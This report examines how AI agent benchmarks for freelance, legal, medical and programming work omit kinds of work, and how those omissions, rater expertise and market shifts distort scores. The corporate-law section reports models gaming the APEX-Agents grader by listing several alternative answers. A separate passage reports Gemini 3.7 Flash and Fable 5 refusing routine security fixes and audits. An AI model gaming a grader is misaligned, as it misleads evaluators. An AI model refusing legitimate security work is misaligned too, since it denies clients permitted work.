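| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories | client contact, teamwork, slow-to-judge work, most legal work, content writing | a standard test needs fixed briefs and quick ratings; privacy; AI already does much of the writing |
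| UpBench | 322 simple jobs in 8 of Upwork's 12 main groups | hourly, multi-stage, open-ended and complex jobs | clear scope and a reasonable chance of success for agents |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | physical work and all other occupations | OpenAI chose largely digital occupations in the nine biggest sectors |

Toloka acknowledges in *Tendem* that its tasks do not fully represent the freelance market. It also lists regulated or expert-level advice and high-stakes decisions as outside the service's intended use, so the test covers roughly the work Toloka intended the service to do. The task categories also leave out design, video, translation and engineering.

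For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's full list of 64 categories and name 18 that they excluded at the outset. They had several reasons:

- **Contact with clients:** tutoring and similar work consists of talking to the client, which an agent with a fixed brief cannot do.
- **Teamwork:** a project manager needs a project team.
- **Slow results:** search engine optimisation, which aims to move a website up the search rankings, takes time to show whether it worked.
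- **Live systems:** testing a client's website requires access to it.
- **Display:** the raters' web viewer cannot run desktop applications.
- **Privacy:** legal files tend to contain personal information.
- **Work AI could already do:** many content-writing projects would have told the researchers little, so they dropped that category and related ones.

They applied the last rule only to whole categories, so they did not remove a project from the remaining categories just because a current model could complete it.

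These rules explain fewer than half of the gaps. The final collection covers 23 categories and leaves out 41, of which the team excluded 18. The other missing categories were eligible, but none of their projects reached the final set. They include accounting and bookkeeping, civil engineering, online shop development, proofreading and lead generation. The client with the spreadsheet of mobile apps posted a lead-generation job, so the index does not cover even that ordinary kind of request.

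UpBench's gaps are nearly the opposite of the index's. Yi and colleagues include writing, accounting and lead generation but have no jobs from design, customer service, IT and networking, or law. The index's largest categories include video, graphic design and 3D modelling. Both collections draw on the same marketplace, but they overlap so little that a difference between their scores may reflect the kind of work more than the agents' ability.

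### Less than 6 percent of spending on Upwork

When it announced the results, Upwork (2025) said that simple jobs like those in UpBench make up less than 6 percent of its gross services volume, the value of the work clients buy through the site. The announcement doesn't explain how Upwork chose which jobs to count as simple, and outsiders can't check the figure without the company's records.

Jobs like these are cheap, so they probably make up far more than 6 percent of the jobs on the site. Upwork states that virtually all of the projects in its test cost less than $500. If simple jobs cost $100 on average and all other jobs $2,000, simple jobs could account for 6 percent of spending but 56 percent of jobs. The share of spending matters more to Upwork's investors, while a new freelancer looking for work has more reason to care about the share of jobs.

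Upwork left out open-ended or highly complex jobs because it considers them unsuited to agents, though it describes such jobs as typical of the vast majority of work on the site.

### How an omission changes the score

Leaving out a kind of work raises an agent's score if the agent does worse on that work than on the rest, and lowers it if the agent does better. The size of the change also depends on how common the work is:

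score on all work − score on tested work = *u* × (*r*ₒ − *r*ₜ),

where *u* is the omitted share of the market, *r*ₒ is the agent's success rate on the omitted work and *r*ₜ is its rate on the tested work.

Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index. If content writing were 10 percent of the market and Fable 5 succeeded on 60 percent of it, adding writing would raise the score by 0.1 × (60 − 15.8) = 4.4 points, to about 20 percent. In Toloka's test, ChatGPT Agent produced Good results on 40.4 percent of tasks. If senior programming were 10 percent of the market and the agent succeeded on 10 percent of it, adding senior programming would lower the score by about 3 points.

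| Omitted work | Collection | Likely effect of the omission on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Content writing | Remote Labor Index | lowers it |
| Desktop and mobile apps | Remote Labor Index | probably lowers it |
| Client contact and teamwork | all four | probably raises it |
| Search engine optimisation | Remote Labor Index | unclear |
| Senior programming, medical and legal advice | Tendem | probably raises it |
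| Complex and open-ended jobs | UpBench | raises it |

The evidence for excluding writing is mixed. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed about half of the writing jobs alone, but the other two agents completed far fewer. Claude's rate is still far above any agent's on the index that year, so including writing would probably have raised at least some scores. The same comparison supports the entry for apps, since all three agents completed more than half of UpBench's software jobs.

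Leaving out regulated work can raise or lower an agent's average score, depending on the other tasks in the collection. If an agent reviews contracts correctly 30 percent of the time, adding contract review would lower an average of 40 percent but raise an average of 16 percent. Most legal documents are text, which agents handle better than the animation and 3D models that fill the Remote Labor Index. Leaving out legal work may therefore raise the scores in Toloka's test and lower them in the index.

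Repeatedly excluding work because AI can do it can also keep the score low while AI takes over more and more of the market. The average drops each time researchers replace a category that has become easy with a harder one. Such a test is still useful for finding what AI cannot do yet, but it is a poor estimate of how much work AI can do.

Leaving out work affects a comparison between two workers less than it affects either worker's score, because hard tasks tend to lower both scores. Tendem's Good rate was 21.3 points above the freelancers'. To lose that overall lead, Tendem would have to trail the freelancers by 85 points on the omitted work if that work made up a fifth of the market, or by 21 points if it made up half. A 21-point deficit is conceivable for medical or legal advice, where a client can hire a qualified freelancer and Toloka says Tendem was not meant to be used.

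### From the tested work to the whole market

Researchers can correct for a collection with the wrong mix of work if they know how common each kind is. The overall success rate is each category's share of the market multiplied by the agent's rate in that category, added up:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where the shares *w* add up to 1.

UpBench's results show how much the mix matters. Imagine one client whose orders are 40 percent sales and marketing, 40 percent admin support and 20 percent translation. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 32, 21 and 17 percent of these jobs, so this client could expect a completion rate of

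0.4 × 32 + 0.4 × 21 + 0.2 × 17 = 24.6 percent.

Another client's orders are 40 percent software, 40 percent data science and 20 percent engineering. Claude completed 68, 64 and 56 percent of the jobs in those categories, so the same calculation gives 64 percent. Some of the rates are rough because they come from as few as 12 jobs, but the difference between the two clients' results is much larger than the differences between most models.

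The shares can be of jobs, hours or spending, whichever fits the question. If they are shares of spending, the success rates should also be weighted by spending, because an agent may complete mainly the cheap jobs in a category, and those make up little of the spending.

The formula fails when a category has no tested jobs, because its rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the tested categories make up a share *c* of the market and the agent succeeds on a share *r* of that part, the overall rate must lie between

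*c* × *r* and *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*).

Suppose the categories in the Remote Labor Index make up 40 percent of the market. Fable 5's 15.8 percent success rate in those categories would then contribute 6.3 points to its success rate across the whole market. That overall rate could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if it fails at everything else, to about 66 percent, if it succeeds at everything else.

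These limits are 1 − *c* apart, here 60 points, whatever the agent scores. Fable 5.2's reported score of 41.3 percent raises the range to between 17 and 77 percent but doesn't narrow it. Testing more projects in the same categories would hardly help either, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Fable 5's score, 12 to 21 percent, widens the range only slightly, to between 5 and 68 percent. A few dozen projects from the missing categories would be more informative than several hundred more 3D models.

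Neither extreme is plausible, so a reader can narrow the range by making an assumption about the untested work. If Fable 5's rate on that work is between 5 and 50 percent, its overall rate is between 9 and 36 percent, though this narrower range depends mainly on the assumption.

The 40 percent figure is an assumption, because the index covers 36 percent of Upwork's categories and a category can contain a handful of jobs or tens of thousands. Mazeika and colleagues find that their collection matches the mix of work on Upwork much more closely than earlier benchmarks, which mostly contain software, research and writing. However, they estimated that mix by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, so a rare kind of work counted as much as a common one. They note that actual jobs are more skewed towards software. Agents tend to be good at software, so the index probably gives too little weight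 to work that agents can do.

Even the 23 covered categories average only about ten projects each. If an agent fails all ten projects in a category, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Researchers could reweight broad groups such as design or data work, but the individual categories are too small to reweight.

### One brief and one delivery

Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that every task shares. Brand and Burnham point out that in the benchmarks they reviewed, agents work in isolation from a company's policies, processes and strategy. An employee who prepares a price quote may know that the customer always pays late or that the company plans to drop the product next month. Removing private information from the files may also simplify the data.

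The collections also favour short working relationships. Mazeika and colleagues avoided categories in which most jobs are long-term contractor roles, and Yi and colleagues omitted contracts with several stages. Staged contracts involve more coordination and negotiation, and the client can see the first stage before deciding what to ask for next. A freelancer who has made a client's monthly report for a year knows which figures the client cares about. None of the tests measure whether an agent could learn this.

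The task collections leave out work in which the client changes the request after seeing early results. For example, a client who wants contacts for a spreadsheet of mobile apps might look at the first 20 and realise that marketing directors never reply. A freelancer would then switch to growth managers for the rest of the list. An agent in one of these tests delivers the whole list before anyone sees it, and raters judge it against the original request.

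It is hard to say whether these conditions improve or worsen agents' results. A complete brief helps an agent that would otherwise guess, but an agent that would have asked a good question does worse when questions are banned. A client who changes their mind creates extra work for freelancers and agents alike. An agent can redo a list in minutes without charging more, but it may make the list worse if it misunderstands the correction.

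Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that puts the relevant documents among unrelated files and half-finished projects. In February 2026, the best model scored 30 percent on it, compared with 74 percent on GDPval, even though its tasks take experts about two hours and GDPval's take about seven. The lower score is consistent with messy files making work harder. But its developers also revised tasks to make them harder for models and used a different scoring method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the messy files.

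Brand and Burnham conclude that a perfect score on these tests would change how people work but would not mean AI could do whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. The same would apply to freelancers, whose work includes finding out what the client wants.

### Maps of what benchmarks cover

Two projects have tried to measure coverage across the whole US economy instead of one marketplace. Both use a language model to match benchmark tasks to O\*NET, the occupational database that OpenAI also used for GDPval.

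In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford analysed 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Wang was also the lead author of the study that recorded freelancers' screens. To save money, they sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks until new ones stopped adding much coverage. They checked 90 of the matches by hand and found that people and the model agreed on about 90 percent.

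One study found that benchmark tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. Other fields where most of the work is digital rarely appear.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, but few involve interacting with other people, which nearly every occupation requires. Wang and colleagues also examined records of agents at work and found that they struggled to coordinate with others, even on simpler tasks. This supports the view that leaving out client contact and teamwork makes agents look more capable than they are.

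GDPval covered the most skills and tied for the most fields. Its public tasks cover 58.5 percent of skills and 47.8 percent of fields, compared with 17.1 percent of skills and 21.7 percent of fields for the Remote Labor Index. This comparison puts the index at a disadvantage because it uses 220 tasks from GDPval and only nine from the index, whose other projects are nearly all private.

These percentages also overstate how much work the collections cover. They correspond to whole numbers of the 23 job families and 41 skills in the researchers' classification, so 47.8 percent is 11 of 23 families. A whole family apparently counts as covered if it has one matching task. A single task on drafting a lease would put law in the covered group, even though it wouldn't test whether an agent can handle immigration cases.

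*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, uses a stricter standard, counting an O\*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark prompts match it. Across 29 benchmarks, 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5 percent) meet this standard, and 208 of 923 occupations (23 percent) have at least one covered task.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
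| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Legal work looks well covered in Mercor's analysis but almost absent in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study. The results are compatible because Mercor counts occupations, while the other study counts benchmark tasks. A few dozen legal prompts can cover most of the seven legal occupations and still make up a tiny share of a collection with thousands of coding tasks. Mercor also limited how many benchmarks it took from each job family and included its own, which cover corporate law. Within law, it found heavy coverage of lawyers' tasks but hardly any coverage of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

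Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover barely or not at all. That figure includes nursing, building and other physical work, so it does not mean that 90 percent of remote work is untested. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks Mercor counted. It left out those that the best models already do well on and, apart from its own, those with fewer than 25 public tasks. The Remote Labor Index would not qualify because it has only ten public projects. Mercor calls its results provisional and warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low. Mercor also makes benchmarks, so it benefits when people think more are needed.

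Both maps fit freelance work poorly. Mazeika and colleagues rejected O\*NET for the index because it describes the continuing duties of an occupation, while a freelancer sells a finished project. Some O\*NET activities, such as retrieving information from electronic sources, are also so general that knowing a benchmark covers them is not very informative. A map of freelance work would need Upwork's categories and the number of jobs in each.

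### How a changing market dates the tasks

Even a collection that matched the market perfectly would become outdated as AI changed what clients pay freelancers to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, finds that clients are combining skills in new ways and that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours.

*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports a decline in older kinds of work. The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer posts in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing posts fell by 32 percent, IT and networking by 27 percent and translation by 20 percent. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of the total in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, their number fell by 29.3 percent, compared with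 19.1 percent for the whole market.

According to the same article, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Nearly all UpBench jobs cost less than that, so its tasks come from the part of the market that is changing most.

The decline may have causes other than AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google's search engine were also sending fewer new clients to Upwork. That could reduce the number of posts in every category, but it does not easily explain why entry-level work fell faster than the rest.

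The Remote Labor Index has no projects from Upwork's category for building AI applications. In Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026*, demand for other AI-related work rose over a year, by 329 percent for AI video generation and editing and by 154 percent for data labelling.

When clients start using agents for the easy jobs instead of posting them, an old task collection overstates how well an agent would do on the jobs that remain. Imagine a market with 100 jobs, of which an agent can complete 30. If clients stop posting 20 of those 30, the same agent can complete only 10 of the remaining 80 jobs, or 12.5 percent. A freelancer looking only at current posts would underestimate how much of the work AI can do, because many of the jobs it can complete are no longer posted. The agent would still complete 30 percent of the old collection, which is a better measure of how much AI has changed the market.

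A fixed collection is therefore suited to tracking AI progress, while a fresh one is suited to describing today's market. Yi and colleagues plan to keep adding new jobs to UpBench. If a later agent scores higher, the agent may be better or the new jobs may be easier. Running the same agent on the old and new jobs would separate the two effects.

Tasks can also stop working when web pages they rely on disappear. Brand and Burnham found two public GDPval tasks with this problem and expect the number to grow.

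### Who chooses the tasks

Toloka leaves out the kinds of work that its Tendem service doesn't accept, which is reasonable for customers who want to know how well Tendem does the work it does accept. The omissions are misleading only when someone applies the 74.5 percent figure to freelance work in general.

Because Toloka published its tasks and results, readers can detect some of the slants in its task collection. Of the 94 tasks, 18 involve collecting business contacts. Tendem had 20 more Good results than the freelancers, so in principle nearly the whole lead could come from contact lists. Anyone who regrades the published work can check this, or recalculate the lead with a different mix of tasks.

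The Remote Labor Index keeps most of its projects private, so newer models should not have been trained on them, whereas they may have been trained on Toloka's tasks, which have been public since November 2025. But outsiders have to trust the index's description of its private projects. This is easier because neither organisation behind the index sells the agents in the original study. An independent auditor could check the private projects without releasing them.

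Upwork's interests are less clear. Its message is that agents need human help. Choosing simple jobs weakens that message because agents are most likely to complete them alone, but giving agents no web access supports it. The statement that these simple jobs are less than 6 percent of volume also reassures investors that AI threatens only a small part of the business. Less than a year later, according to PYMNTS, Upwork lowered its forecast for 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million and said it was assuming faster automation by AI.

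Upwork also has a commercial reason to measure agents accurately. Rabinovich, its technology chief, says the work on the site breaks down into roughly 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. People Managing People points out that a company selling work by the task needs to know which tasks an agent can finish alone, because it loses money when it guesses wrong. Upwork's records could also show how common each task is. Publishing these figures would let other researchers reweight their results without revealing any client's job.

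## Tests of legal, medical and senior programming work

Toloka excluded medical advice, legal advice and senior programming from its comparison. Other researchers have tested all three, and as of late 2026 the best models score well on many of these tests. Few compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and hardly any measure how long a client would wait or what the work would cost.

### Why specialist work is hard to test

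Realistic medical and legal tasks need confidential files, such as a patient's record or a client's contracts. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* used records from Imperial College Healthcare, a network of five hospitals in northwest London. The study needed committee approval and a secure computing environment, and its test set contained nine hospital stays. The researchers could not have posted those records on Upwork for a freelancer to summarize. Other researchers invent the files or avoid such work. GDPval, for example, leaves out tasks that need personal information, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

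Doctors and lawyers also work under a licence and are accountable for their mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about equal to their own writing and changed roughly 8 percent of the text. But they reported no significant time saving, because they remained responsible for the text and had to check every line.

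A rare mistake can also cost more than the work itself. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their savings estimates for GDPval leave out the cost of catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders called roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which is at most 1.8 percent of all its deliverables. If each of these errors went uncaught and cost $20,000, the expected loss would be up to about $360 per task, about the average cost of the expert's work ($361). Experts make costly errors too, but GDPval does not measure how often.

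Qualified raters are scarce and expensive. An expert's review of one GDPval deliverable costs an estimated $86. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) pools 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies, all given by just 11 physicians. AI can take over some of this work. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which covered a single AI product, AI-written rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as clinicians' rubrics. The rankings of AI outputs they produced agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians' rankings agreed with each other.

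When no expert rater checks the work, the client often cannot do it instead. Clinicians surveyed by Scale AI described cases in which a model could complete the task superficially but miss why a particular patient is an exception. A patient reading the advice would probably miss this too.

Models sometimes refuse specialist work. When Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, tested agents on programming tasks, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of the wording of the bug report. Fable 5 had earlier refused a security audit. A refusal lowers a score as much as a bad answer does, but it harms the client less because the client knows at once to hire someone else.

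### Corporate law

APEX-Agents, the test from Mercor that puts relevant documents among unrelated files, has 160 tasks in corporate law. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out each project, with one of them playing the customer, and wrote emails, did research and produced documents (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). The 12 legal projects contain an average of 161 files each, and the lawyers estimated that a task would take 2.4 hours.

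Lawyers also wrote a rubric for each task, averaging between four and five criteria. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the agent passes only if its work meets all of them. The grader agreed with human experts on 98.5 percent of 747 verdicts. Other experts did 96 of the benchmark's 480 tasks from scratch, but Vidgen and colleagues used this work to correct the tasks and time estimates. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether a lawyer would pass more tasks than an agent.

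The best score on the law tasks was 25.9 percent in January 2026, and the best overall score was 30 percent in February. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 73.4 percent on the law tasks, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*.

Some of the rise in scores over the year came from a flaw in the grading. In July, Mercor found that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The grader checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so a model could raise its score by listing alternatives. A client given a memo with three different liability figures would still need a lawyer to choose one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new grader that gives such answers no credit. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points.

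The September revision also keeps only 80 tasks per profession and adds missing information to the files, so its scores are not comparable with February's. Fable 5.1 led at first with 68.6 percent, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 percent. These figures cover banking and consulting as well as law. Results vary from one run to the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading models in September, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3 percent of tasks.

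Agents do much worse on a test that requires finished legal documents. Harvey LAB contains 1,749 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and grades work such as memos and contracts with proposed changes marked. The best score Mercor lists is 27.4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. In APEX-Agents, only 20 of the original 160 law tasks require a file, and the rest need a written reply. A freelance client usually pays for a document, so Harvey LAB is probably the better guide to that kind of job.

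Another test, RedlineBench, includes some of the back-and-forth that the main studies leave out. Its 140 tasks come from three contract negotiations, each with four alternating turns. The best model scores 49.5 percent.

### GDPval's lawyers and nurses

GDPval compares AI's legal and medical work with that of specialists. Its 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, but not physicians.

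Patwardhan and colleagues chart the win rates of the 2025 models by occupation. In some occupations every model did badly, while in others several came close to the experts. The chart is weak evidence about any one profession, because each has only five public tasks. Grading each task nine times reduces the effect of a single grader's taste but does not make the tasks more varied. If a model would win about half of all legal tasks, its rate on a random five could easily be 40 points too high or too low. OpenAI's full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation, and grading those would narrow the margin to about 18 points.

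GDPval also publishes rubrics for its tasks, and these can miss what a specialist would look for. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines a 54-point rubric for a compliance task. The rubric covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations, but not everything in the request.

### Written medical work

The largest recent comparison concerns discharge summaries, the reports hospitals send to a patient's family doctor. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which physicians checked 1,294 summaries against the full patient records. Clinicians wrote 649 of them, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the other 645.

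| | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong information, potential harm score of 3 or more | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Follow-up plan, potential harm score of 3 or more | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The physicians were also 22 percentage points more likely to sign off an AI summary with minor or no edits. This standard is close to Toloka's Good label, except that the raters know the field. This is good evidence that AI can match ordinary hospital paperwork, although a quarter of the AI summaries had a high harm score. The patients' median stay was three days, and longer cases may be harder to summarise.

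Clinicians write discharge summaries in a hurry between patients. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that conventional reports are often late or incomplete, and that other studies of AI summaries have had mixed results. AI can do worse than people when the human baseline is stronger. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists preferred summaries of medical research by human experts to those by three older models. They valued details such as doses, and the judgement that comes from treating patients.

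The physicians who set the human baseline for OpenAI's HealthBench Professional also had plenty of time. The test contains 525 conversations in which a clinician asks for help with a patient, a document or research. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. Mercor now lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.5.

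OpenAI sells the product that won, but it also filled the test with cases that were hard for models. About a third of the cases come from sessions in which doctors tried to make a model fail. A greater concern is that a rubric can reward an answer for making more points, although the scoring adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

Physicians who rate medical advice without knowing who wrote it may prefer AI's writing for reasons other than its medical content. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), blinded physicians rated AI advice for discharged patients above other physicians' advice, but the AI's lead was much smaller on accuracy (2.45 against 2.28) than on some other qualities. Several of the AI's answers were less accurate than the physician's.

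### From SWE-Lancer to whole programs

Programming is easier to test because a computer can run the result. In February 2025, Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published *SWE-Lancer*, a collection of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some, the model wrote code that had to pass tests checked by experienced engineers. In others, it chose between freelancers' proposals, and the researchers compared its choice with the hiring manager's. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, successfully completed jobs worth about $400,000.

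Like the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Lancer uses paid freelance work and counts the dollars an agent could have earned. Developers now report results on other tests. The scores below are the highest that Mercor lists.

| Test | What the agent does | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes reported problems in 12 public Python projects | 98.2% |
| APEX-SWE | builds connected systems and finds the causes of outages | 67.6% |
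| FrontierCode | writes changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 54.6% |
| ProgramBench | rebuilds a whole program from its documentation and a working copy | 20.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has all four top scores. Models have nearly solved SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks have been public for years and models may have seen the answers in training. Mercor added 50 new tasks in the same style, and Fable 5 scored 78.7 percent on the extended version, compared with 95.9 percent on the original, though the new tasks may also be harder.

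Besides fixing isolated faults, senior programmers decide how to structure a system and keep it maintainable. Agents score lower as tests come closer to this broader work. FrontierCode checks whether a change follows the project's conventions and stays within its scope, as a senior reviewer would. Even ProgramBench gives the agent a finished program to copy, so it never has to find out what the client needs.

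### Paid specialists, time and price

| Test | Professional's work on the same task | Who or what rates it | Time and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | only to check the tasks | AI grader with experts' rubrics | experts' hours on 96 tasks |
| GDPval | yes | experts in the occupation | estimates of both |
| London discharge summaries | yes, from normal hospital work | physicians | neither |
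| HealthBench Professional | yes, with unlimited time | physicians' rubrics | neither |
| SWE-Lancer | yes, paid freelance work | software tests, managers' choices | price of the human work |
| Agents on Rails | no | pass or fail on each run | agent's time and cost |

The last row shows the Ruby on Rails project's test. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. The total cost was $75, or about $1.30 per success. Kryukov and Petrov did not hire a programmer to do the same tasks, so the saving is unknown.

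Toloka timed agents and professionals on the same jobs from posting to delivery, but none of these tests does. They provide some of the missing evidence on quality and almost none on turnaround time and price.

The review-and-repair formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a lawyer could save, based on the law scores. Suppose a lawyer checks every answer from GPT-6 Astra and redoes the 26.6 percent that fail. If checking takes 27 percent of the time needed to do the task, as in GDPval, the lawyer spends about 54 percent of the usual time (27 + 26.6). The physicians who had to verify every line of their AI drafts noticed no such saving, so 27 percent may be too low for work that carries legal responsibility.

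### A memo that looks ready

In one of Mercor's law tasks, the agent has to calculate the maximum liability of two companies under the US Oil Pollution Act after an accident involving a ship, the M/V Red Room. It needs a claim summary, the legal authority and a survey of the ship, and must write a memo stating which company is liable for more. The expected answer is that both are liable for the same amount, $56,709,300 each.

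The Act limits liability according to the ship's size. The expected figure fits a double-hulled tanker of 29,847 gross tons at $1,900 per ton, the rate printed in the Act. For a single-hulled tanker the rate is $3,000, which gives $89,541,000. An agent that misreads the hull type in the survey could cite the right law, multiply correctly and still overstate the limit by about $33 million. Another agent might split the limit between the companies and give each $28,354,650.

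A general rater using Toloka's labels would rate the memo Good for completeness and style, because it is clear and answers every question. A rater who doesn't know the Act would also have little reason to mark down accuracy. A maritime lawyer would reject the memo and would also ask when the accident happened, because the Coast Guard raises the rates for inflation, and whether gross negligence caused it, because then the limit doesn't apply. Mercor's three criteria cover only the two figures and the conclusion that they are equal, so even a memo that passes might need more work.

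*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. It found strong medical content and no invented clinical facts. The letters were weaker on administrative details that insurers need to process a request, such as billing codes and the period of authorisation. A general rater, or even a doctor who leaves such letters to office staff, could approve a letter that the insurer would send back.

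Suppose specialists would accept a share *s* of results, and general raters pass all of those along with a share *m* of the faulty ones. The Good rate is then

*G* = *s* + *m*(1 − *s*).

If specialists would accept 40 percent of an agent's legal memos and general raters wrongly pass 60 percent of the rest, the agent's Good rate is 76 percent. A freelance lawyer's faults might be easier to see. If specialists would accept 70 percent of the lawyer's memos and general raters wrongly pass only 10 percent of the rest, the lawyer's Good rate is 73 percent, so the agent scores higher despite doing worse work. If general raters wrongly pass the same share of both workers' bad memos, the lawyer still scores higher, but by less than specialists' ratings would show.

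This matters less for Toloka's published results, because a careful person can check most contact lists and spreadsheets without special training. The 74.5 percent figure for Tendem would be much less reliable if the same raters had judged contracts or treatment plans.

An evaluator could correct for faults that general raters miss by paying specialists to check only a random sample of the results those raters called Good. If specialists accepted 40 of 50, a Good rate of 76 percent would fall to about 61 percent, give or take 8 points. At GDPval's average review cost, those 50 checks would cost about $4,300. Specialists would also need to check some of the rejected work, in case general raters had turned down sound advice because it was short or plainly formatted.
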